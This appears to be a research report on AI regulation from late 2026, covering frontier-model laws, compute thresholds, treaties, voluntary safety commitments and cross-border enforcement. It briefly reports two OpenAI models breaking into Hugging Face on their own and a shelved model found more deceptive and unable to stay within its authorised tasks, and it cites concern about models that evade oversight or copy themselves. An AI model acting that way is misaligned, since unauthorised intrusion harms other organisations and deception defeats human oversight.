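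An amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the article containing this ban and replaced it with a text close to California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text does not ban deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and its section on violations provides for monetary penalties but does not mention injunctions. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

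Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection had merit, since a developer could not have known in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. But courts routinely apply reasonableness standards to doctors and carmakers, and the legislature could have defined the term more closely instead of dropping the ban.

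The amended act still sets a shorter normal deadline than California's law for reporting critical safety incidents, at 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both also require large developers to send a state office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. China's chatbot rules do not cover internal use.

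The amended act's only rule against deploying a model is a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failure to file, but it cannot block a registered developer's model on the ground that the model is dangerous.

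### South Korea

South Korea's Framework Act requires developers of very large models to assess and manage risks. Under its implementing decree, a model is covered only if it reaches 10^26 FLOP, is state of the art, and meets a test of how severe its effects could be. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is therefore classed as carrying systemic risk in the EU but falls outside Korea's category. They also note that the Korean act does not name any catastrophic dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

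The act lets the science ministry order a company to stop or correct a violation, with a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring the order. The ministry could use this power against a developer that skipped its risk assessment. It would be harder to use against one that assessed the risks properly, found a serious danger and released the model anyway, because the act does not define which dangers are too great.

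### Stop powers in the US Congress

No general federal statute in the United States lets officials block a frontier model because it is unsafe. Members of Congress proposed several approaches in 2026. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which would suspend state laws on AI development, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). News reports on the draft mention no power to stop a release, so an auditor who found a nerve-agent risk in a model could apparently only report it.

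A bipartisan House bill from July, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) writes in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could also restrict risky models. The sponsors were responding to an incident that month in which two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. OpenAI confirmed the intrusion, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

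Of the three proposals, the Senate draft that Stan reported in September would go furthest, because it would let the federal government block a model it considers unsafe. It is the only one that would clearly restore what New York gave up.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable for models since August 2026 | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
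| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody under this act |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Replaced in March 2026 | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody on grounds of danger |
| South Korea's Framework Act | In force | The science ministry, if the developer breaks the act's duties |
| US House draft, June 2026 | Not law | No such power reported |
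| US House "kill switch" bill, July 2026 | Not law | Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |
| US Senate draft, September 2026 | Not law | The federal government, if it finds the model unsafe |

When officials may act matters as much as whether they may. A kill switch helps if a model on a company's own servers starts attacking other networks, but not if the model has already told someone how to make a nerve agent or thousands of people have downloaded it. A power to block release covers both of these cases, but officials would have to judge a model before seeing what the public does with it. They might hold back a useful system because of a danger that never appears, or favour one company over another. The case for such a power therefore depends largely on how well tests before release can predict harm.

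None of these proposals was close to passing in mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

### How the compute test works

All of these laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters (the values the model learns) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. The six comes from the arithmetic done on each token. For each parameter, training takes about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

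For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. EU law would therefore require the developer to carry out a risk assessment and adversarial testing, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and Korea's rules for very large models would not apply. With the same number of parameters, the model would cross 10^26 FLOP only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only the parameters in use.

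Legislators like a training-compute test because a developer can work out the result before training begins. A test of dangerous abilities needs an existing model, and its result depends on how skilfully the testers prompt it. But compute measures the effort put into training a model rather than its abilities, and several techniques can make a model more capable without much changing its training-compute figure.

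In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of answers from the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of California's threshold. Even if the law also counted the compute used to generate the answers, it would add only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it may keep much of a particular dangerous skill.

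An earlier version of New York's bill treated models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models. The amended act's definition omits distilled models, so they are covered only if they exceed the compute threshold on their own.

The amount of computation also doesn't measure how much training after the main run changes a model. New York's act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model increased computation by 10 percent with such training, the total would rise to just under 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The model might have become far better at finding security holes in software, yet it would still be well below 10^26.

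Users can also make a model more capable after release by letting it reason longer about each question, or by running many copies that check one another's work. None of this computation counts as training, so a model could fail a dangerous task with little computation and succeed with more, without its legal status changing.

As developers find more efficient ways to train models, they need less computation to reach the same level of ability, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The threshold can also cover a large model that poses little danger.

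One remedy is to use compute only as a first filter. The EU does this by letting developers rebut the presumption and allowing the Commission to designate models below the threshold. Korea's additional conditions can exempt a large but harmless model from the duties but cannot bring in a small and dangerous one. Schwab and colleagues report that Korea can also designate models, which might fill that gap. California and New York define a frontier model by compute alone.

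### Whether criminal law already covers the worst acts

One objection to limits on AI models is that they are unnecessary because the worst acts are already crimes. Someone who uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent breaks the law on chemical weapons, and someone who uses one to swindle a bank's customers commits fraud. These laws carry long prison sentences, apply regardless of a model's size, and do not go out of date when training methods change. They also don't restrict legitimate users, whereas a rule against releasing a model capable of advanced chemistry could deprive thousands of researchers of a useful tool because of what a few criminals might do with it.

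The objection is convincing for most misuse of AI, such as fraud with a cloned voice, which does not need a new frontier-model law. The objection is weaker for harms that society cannot reverse, because criminal law usually punishes the offender afterwards. Police can sometimes step in earlier, since planning or attempting a serious crime is often an offence, but they first have to learn of the plan. That may be difficult when a person works alone at home with a downloaded model.

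Criminal law also seldom applies to the company that released the model. To convict a developer of helping with an attack, prosecutors would generally have to prove that it knew about the crime or intended to assist. They could rarely prove this about a developer that released a capable model and hoped nobody would misuse it, even if its own staff had warned of the danger. Victims might sue for negligence, but only after the harm had occurred.

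Some criminal laws apply to tools, such as Britain's offence covering software for generating child sexual abuse images. The bill that contained it became the Crime and Policing Act in April 2026. A similar offence for AI designed to produce chemical weapons would be easy to draft. Because it would depend on what the AI was designed for, it would not cover a general-purpose model that has the same capability and many harmless uses, just as the British offence does not cover general image generators.

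The break-in at Hugging Face exposes another gap in the law. Hacking laws punish people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If a model breaks in without anyone at the company telling it to, there may be no offender to charge. California and New York address this in their definitions of catastrophic risk by asking whether the act would have been a crime if a human had committed it. Both states require companies to assess and disclose the risk, but let them decide whether to release the model.

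## International treaties and voluntary commitments

The first binding treaty on AI contains no list of bans and has not entered into force. The other international texts on AI are soft law, including a UNESCO recommendation, a G7 code of conduct, two texts from a 2024 summit in Seoul and a declaration from Paris in November 2026. The strictest promise in these texts comes from sixteen AI developers, which pledged in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently, though each company sets its own threshold.

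### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. Most of the text is general duties, such as protecting privacy and equality when public authorities use AI, and giving people whose rights a system has violated an effective way to complain (Council of Europe, 2024).

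Article 16 comes closest to a red line. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or for another suitable response, when the party itself considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose the police in a member country want to identify everyone who attends a demonstration. If the government considers this compatible with human rights, Article 16 does not oblige it to consider a ban. If it has doubts, it must assess whether to ban the practice, but it may choose another measure, such as requiring a judge's approval. Another member country could ban the practice outright, and both would comply with the article. Their other human-rights obligations would still apply, so a government that openly called a use incompatible with human rights could hardly let it continue unchanged.

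The article covers uses of AI but not capabilities. The convention also excludes national defence. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

Under Article 3, the convention's duties apply automatically to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private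 companies.

The Dutch government's record of the treaty, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, contains three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's duties to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. If an employer in Oslo used AI to reject job applicants, Norway would have to apply the convention's rules on equality and remedies to that employer. Ukraine could handle the same conduct in Kyiv differently, as long as it could defend its approach as consistent with the treaty's purpose.

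None of these duties binds anyone yet, because the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and a waiting period of about three months. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October the Treaty Database still listed the EU's ratification as the only one.

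The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, including Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The United States, Canada and Japan have also signed, but with three ratifications reserved for member states and one supplied by the EU, they could supply at most one of the five.

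Some websites misreport the treaty's status. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) states that Britain, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch record shows no ratification by Britain or Norway, and France is not among the individual signatories.

Once the convention is in force, each party must have an independent body to oversee its compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no power to fine governments. The conference can also consider additions to the treaty, so parties could later negotiate a list of banned uses.

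Ratification changes little for the EU, which already has ten bans. The convention could matter more in a country with no AI statute, because the government would have to consider bans and report its measures to other states.

### What governments have promised

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has the most direct wording. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* states that AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance. Member states adopted it in November 2021, including China but not the United States, which was not a member at the time.

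The sentence has no exceptions, unlike the EU's ban on social scoring, but the word "should" creates no legal duty. The recommendation also does not define mass surveillance, so a government that put face-recognition cameras on every street could say that it was only looking for criminals.

The Hiroshima Process of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, produced a code of conduct for companies in October 2023. The code offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced AI systems, who "should follow these actions", including assessing risks and securing their models. The code is not legally binding, since a company may decline to endorse it. AGORA's summary of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* nevertheless states that the code "prohibits" applications that undermine democratic values or human rights.

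In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU discussed dangerous AI capabilities. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported in its headline that they would "set red lines on AI risk". The UK government's summary, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is cautiously worded. The ministers "acknowledge our role" in identifying thresholds of severe risk and "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers on defining them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. A government could keep this commitment by attending one meeting, without proposing anything.

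However, it names specific dangers, including models that give non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying themselves without explicit human approval. Chinese and Western scientists had named much the same dangers in Beijing two months earlier. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024).

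The most recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. Unlike the ministerial statement, it contains promises by both governments and companies. The wording in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) varies in strength from one subject to the next:

- Developers "commit to disclose" what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
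- They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They merely "acknowledge the risk" that users will strip the safeguards from models with downloadable weights.
- Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, but do not promise to pass any.

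The shutdown promise is the most concrete, because an outsider with access could check whether a company has the mechanism. But the call does not specify when the company must use it. Some signatories, such as Mistral AI, have published model weights, and the promise does not extend to downloaded copies of those models.

The signatories also commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds nothing in countries that have no such standards.

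The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration remained open to others. The Dutch version added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names verification as one of the areas that urgently need results and the Canadian version omits it.

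*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration contains no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Seven weeks earlier, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France had not signed that appeal, according to the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

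The table sets these texts beside the promise that companies made in Seoul.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Operative words | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | UNESCO's member states | "should not be used" | A government uses AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | The G7, as guidance for companies | "should follow these actions" | A company endorses the code and ignores it |
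| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 governments and the EU | "plan to collaborate" | Almost nothing, since the text requires no result |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | "commit not to develop or deploy" | A company releases a model whose risk exceeds its own threshold |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | "commit to disclose", "commit to implement" | A developer hides a known risk or cannot shut down a model it controls |

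### How a company sets its own threshold

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day before ministers met. The 16 companies that agreed to them included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI from the United States, Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. In the British government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes of the testing organisation METR welcomed the companies' agreement to set out "red lines".

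Each company has to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Suppose a developer chooses as its threshold a model that outsiders could use to break into a well-defended company network without expert help. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), it would proceed as follows:

1. It explains how it arrived at the threshold and gives examples of situations it would find intolerable. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate".
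2. It tests its models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It also monitors how close they come to the threshold. Suppose that a new model breaks into the test network in six of ten attempts.
3. It adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests and protecting the weights from theft.
4. It judges the risk that remains. If the risk is below the threshold, the company may go ahead. If no safeguard can bring it that low, the company must not develop or deploy the model "at all".

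The commitments also state that a company's approach "may evolve", provided that it explains the change publicly. This provision covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise to stop. The developer could therefore rewrite its threshold to count only attacks on power grids, publish its reasons and release the model. It could then argue that it had followed the commitments throughout.

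Companies should be allowed to revise their thresholds for good reasons. A company that set its thresholds in 2024 knew little about the models of 2026, a test may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a threshold may need to be stricter. But the company that decides on a revision also profits from the release. The commitments don't prohibit applying a revision to a model already in testing, though such a rule would remove much of this conflict of interest.

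A company can withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, called the commitments more real than almost any alternative. It said they do not settle where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are good enough, questions it considered crucial but hard to settle in a commitment. The author regretted that the text did not address models that companies use only internally. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call now covers internal use, but sets no limit on how dangerous such a model may be.

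### Whether companies kept their promises

The easiest promise to check was that the companies would publish their frameworks by the summit in France, which took place in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, the chip maker NVIDIA and the start-up Magic, joined later. Mistral AI, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu.ai were not on the list.

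xAI, one of the ten, had only a draft by that date. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline and published the framework in August 2025. By then it had released a new flagship model, Grok 4.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Most frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would tolerate or specify clearly when it would pause development, although the Seoul promise to stop depends on both.

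The criteria are demanding, and the companies never agreed to them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is a fairer test because it grades companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

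That result may exaggerate the problem, because the study counted only what companies had disclosed. A firm that kept its excellent security secret would score zero. The study does show that the public often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that had published or updated frameworks in 2025, so the practice continued after the summit deadline. The count does not show whether a framework has changed a decision. Evidence on that comes mostly from individual cases.

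### A shelved model and a dropped pledge

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

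No authority had ordered OpenAI to hold the model back, so the case is evidence that a company's own standards can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the Seoul commitments stopped this one, because OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons for caution. Two of its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict their models.

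Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (TIME, 2026) reports that the company adopted a new version without that unconditional pledge in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, less careful ones would set the pace.

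Anthropic published and explained the change, as the Seoul text requires. But the text's promise to stop has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. The new policy is consistent with that promise only if the provision on revisions allows a company to add conditions to it.

How much each company stood to lose may explain part of the contrast. OpenAI gave up one model and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic's old pledge could have halted its main business for an unknown length of time. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they fit the view that companies are most likely to restrain themselves voluntarily when the restraint is short and they lose little by it.

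Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", because a company with stricter standards than its competitors falls behind. He reports a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to avoid this. Developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

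Common limits would remove the advantage of being the least careful, provided every serious competitor joined and could detect cheating by the others. Fauchet doubts that an agreement among a few companies, or one country's rules, could achieve this. However, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes hold back without such an agreement.

### When soft law becomes binding

Supporters of voluntary commitments often defend them as a first step towards legislation. Companies and governments can agree on a pledge in months, test its wording and learn what is practical. Legislators can then make the workable parts compulsory. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, argued in the British announcement of the Seoul commitments that they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

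California's SB 53 partly supports his view. The commitments asked companies to publish safety frameworks, and 16 months later the state required its largest frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The legislature noted in the act that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The EU's code of practice also builds on company frameworks.

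California enacted only part of the Seoul text into law, and each company still chooses and revises its own threshold. New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would have gone further, but the legislature repealed it.

The ministers' plan for shared thresholds has produced no law. They hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit in February 2025, but that summit's final statement contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The Paris Call, 21 months later, committed its signatories to establishing a common framework for evaluating models, but it also set no limits.

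In California, a single legislature had authority over many of the leading developers, and most of them were already publishing frameworks, so the new duty added little burden. The ministers, by contrast, needed governments with competing AI industries to agree on limits that no company had accepted. A shared threshold would also have forced some developers to stop at a point they had not chosen.

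Soft law can easily get too much credit when a binding rule resembles an earlier declaration. The European Commission proposed the EU's ban on social scoring in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its matching recommendation. Soft law can also delay legislation, because a government under pressure to act can point to companies' pledges and wait to see whether they work.

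## How far a ban reaches beyond its own territory

A statute covers a foreign company only if the company has one of the connections that the statute names. AI laws mostly use three: the company sells in the territory, somebody there uses its system's output, or the company does business there. A voluntary pledge can cover what a company does anywhere in the world, but authorities cannot enforce it as they can a statute.

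The Texas act most explicitly bases its reach on business ties to the state. It covers anyone who advertises or does business in Texas, anyone whose product or service Texans use, and anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. The act therefore covers a Toronto company with no office in Texas once people in Houston use its chatbot.

### Foreign companies under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* sets out whom the regulation covers, and its list of prohibited practices binds nobody else.

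The EU AI Act clearly covers an American company that sells French employers a webcam program for spotting angry staff. Article 2 applies the act to every provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The French employers are covered too, because they are deployers located in the EU.

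Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers a foreign provider or deployer if somebody uses the system's output in the EU. For example, a hotel chain in Madrid might send recordings of its receptionists' calls to a firm in São Paulo, which runs emotion-recognition software on its own servers and emails back a list of the employees who sounded angry. The firm falls under the act even though its software never left Brazil. According to the recitals, this rule stops European companies from avoiding the act by outsourcing the work.

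The emotion-recognition ban prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so the firm could still argue that it used the system only in Brazil. The European Commission describes the newest bans in similar territorial terms, as covering systems placed on the EU market, put into service or "used in the EU". However, AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) interprets the bans as applying to a system that runs abroad and produces an output in the EU. This interpretation fits the purpose of the output rule better. In practice, a Spanish authority would probably start with the hotel chain, which is in Madrid and arguably uses the system through a contractor.

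It is also unclear how strong the link to the EU must be. The recitals refer to output "intended to be used" there, but the article does not mention intention. If the firm had written its list for a hotel in Recife and the manager had forwarded it to a colleague in Seville, the article's wording could cover the firm, but the recitals suggest that the firm would not be covered.

The ban probably does not apply just because the victim lives in the EU. Article 2 mentions affected people located in the EU, but its rules for foreign companies depend on where the system is sold and where its output is used. If a man in Brazil uses a site closed to Europeans to make a nude image from a photograph of a woman in Lisbon, and keeps the image to himself, the ban would probably not cover the site.

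Article 2 also exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, as long as fundamental rights are adequately protected. A Canadian police force could therefore use a system under such an agreement and pass the result to Spanish detectives without falling under the act.

### Selling abroad what is banned at home

The AI Act does not stop an EU company from exporting a system it may not sell in the EU. A Dutch company that makes software for reading pupils' emotions from their faces may not sell it to a school in Utrecht, but the act does not stop it from selling the same software to a school in Jakarta. The act defines "placing on the market" and "putting into service" by reference to the EU, and the Indonesian sale is neither. AlgorithmWatch calls this a "dangerous loophole".

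The Dutch company could export the software freely, but it might break the ban if it instead ran the software itself in Utrecht and sent the Indonesian school only the results. It would then arguably be a deployer located in the EU, and Article 2 covers such deployers wherever their customers are.

The European Parliament tried to close this gap in its June 2023 negotiating position, which would have extended the regulation to providers and distributors in the EU that supplied prohibited systems abroad. During the final negotiations that December, Amnesty International accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard" for being ready to allow these exports (*Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*). The final act left the provision out. The 2026 amendment changed other parts of Article 2 but did not add an export ban.

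Amnesty International pointed out that companies based in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had produced surveillance systems that China used against Uyghurs, and that police in occupied East Jerusalem had used a Dutch company's cameras. These sales make a strong moral case for export controls, but a ban that copied the EU's list would not necessarily have stopped them. The list does not prohibit cameras, and even within the EU a company may sell police the equipment for live facial recognition.

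Many of the bans depend on context, which makes them hard to turn into export rules. The Dutch company's software would be illegal in a European classroom but could be lawful in a shop. An exporter would have to find out how each foreign customer planned to use the software, and a customer could lie.

Exports are easier to ban when a system's only purpose is forbidden. The EU already bans exports of equipment that has no practical use except torture or execution, and it could treat a generator of child sexual abuse material the same way. The EU's 2021 export-control regulation can require a licence for some surveillance tools if they may be used for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. This licensing requirement lets a government refuse a particular sale, but it does not ban the export of everything on the AI Act's list.

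### The power to make a rule and the power to enforce it

A legislature can regulate foreign conduct that affects its own population. Enforcing those rules abroad is much harder, because an authority may not search an office or seize a server in another country without that country's consent, and courts are generally unwilling to collect another country's fines.

The authority therefore needs something it can act on in its territory, such as an office, a bank account or a supplier the offender depends on. Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, as NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) notes, so an Irish regulator can at least locate them. The operator of an anonymous website on a foreign server may have no assets in Europe to seize. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but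 it doesn't require this for prohibited systems because selling them there is illegal.

Before the AI Act, the Clearview AI case had already shown how wide this gap can be. The New York company collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a service for searching them. In 2022, data-protection regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Dutch regulator imposed €30.5 million in 2024.

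These fines add up to almost €96 million. After the Dutch decision, Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that EU data-protection law did not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said that European authorities had still found no way to enforce their decisions. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who might be easier to reach if they travelled to Europe.

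In Britain, a tribunal cancelled Clearview's £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it considered the company's work for foreign police to be outside British data-protection law. An appeal tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, more than three years after the fine was imposed. The regulator won on jurisdiction, but the ruling did not itself result in payment.

American courts had more power over Clearview than European authorities did, because the company could not treat an American court as foreign. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which was not obviously stricter than Europe's, and agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database.

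The EU's newer ban on face scraping, in the AI Act, might not apply to Clearview. AlgorithmWatch names the company as an example of what the ban covers, which would be right if Clearview supplied European customers. EU data-protection law can apply to a foreign company because it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule based on whose faces are in a database. If Clearview sold only to American police who used the results in America, it could plausibly argue that the ban did not apply, even though its database contained Europeans' faces.

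### The nudification sites on the first day

The EU's ban on nudification tools faced the same difficulty. An analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the news site Indicator found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*).

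The researchers used estimates from the web-traffic company Similarweb and checked that morning whether the sites opened in Germany and Italy. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU, so they could keep about five-sixths of their traffic if they blocked visitors from the EU.

The researchers also uploaded a photograph to the ten sites. It was realistic but AI-generated, because using a real person's picture without consent would have been wrong. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly asked users to confirm, through a checkbox or a pop-up warning, that they had the person's consent.

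The ban protects only identifiable people, so this test does not prove that any site broke it. A site could in theory accept an invented face but reject a photograph of a real person who had not consented, although a checkbox could hardly distinguish the two. But the researchers warned that the sites still online lacked meaningful safeguards, according to NewsIreland.EU. A press release on the analysis from Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), states that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards. Mantzarlis is more cautious, writing that it is unclear whether the sites can prevent abuse. He suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photographs or set up a legal way to test the sites with donated pictures of real people.

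The one site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. This fits the view that a ban works best on companies that an EU authority can reach. But it is only one site, and NewsIreland.EU does not explain who took it down or why.

The check shows that most of the large sites had not withdrawn from Germany and Italy by the deadline. It cannot show whether fewer Europeans used the sites afterwards, because its traffic figures were from before the ban began. It also covered only the first day, before authorities could complete a case under the new ban.

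Authorities can still pressure the companies that these sites rely on. The analysis found sites using Cloudflare and Google services, and advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. The European Commission asked Meta, Google and Apple that day how they were keeping such tools from spreading.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed duties for app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars. Agora researchers searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. A gateway page does not generate anything, so a ban on AI systems may not cover its owner. The researchers want the EU's rules to cover these pages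 too.

A government can also have the sites blocked. According to Digital Watch, British ministers under Keir Starmer planned guidance requiring internet providers to block sites that host abusive intimate images and refuse to comply with the law. Blocking needs no cooperation from a site's owner, but the owner can move to a new address, and users can hide their location with a virtual private network. Search results can also outlast a site. Shultz and colleagues found records for 26 members of the Parliament still in a search index although the domains were gone, and propose that search engines remove all results for a domain once authorities have seized it.

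### Why downloadable weights defeat borders

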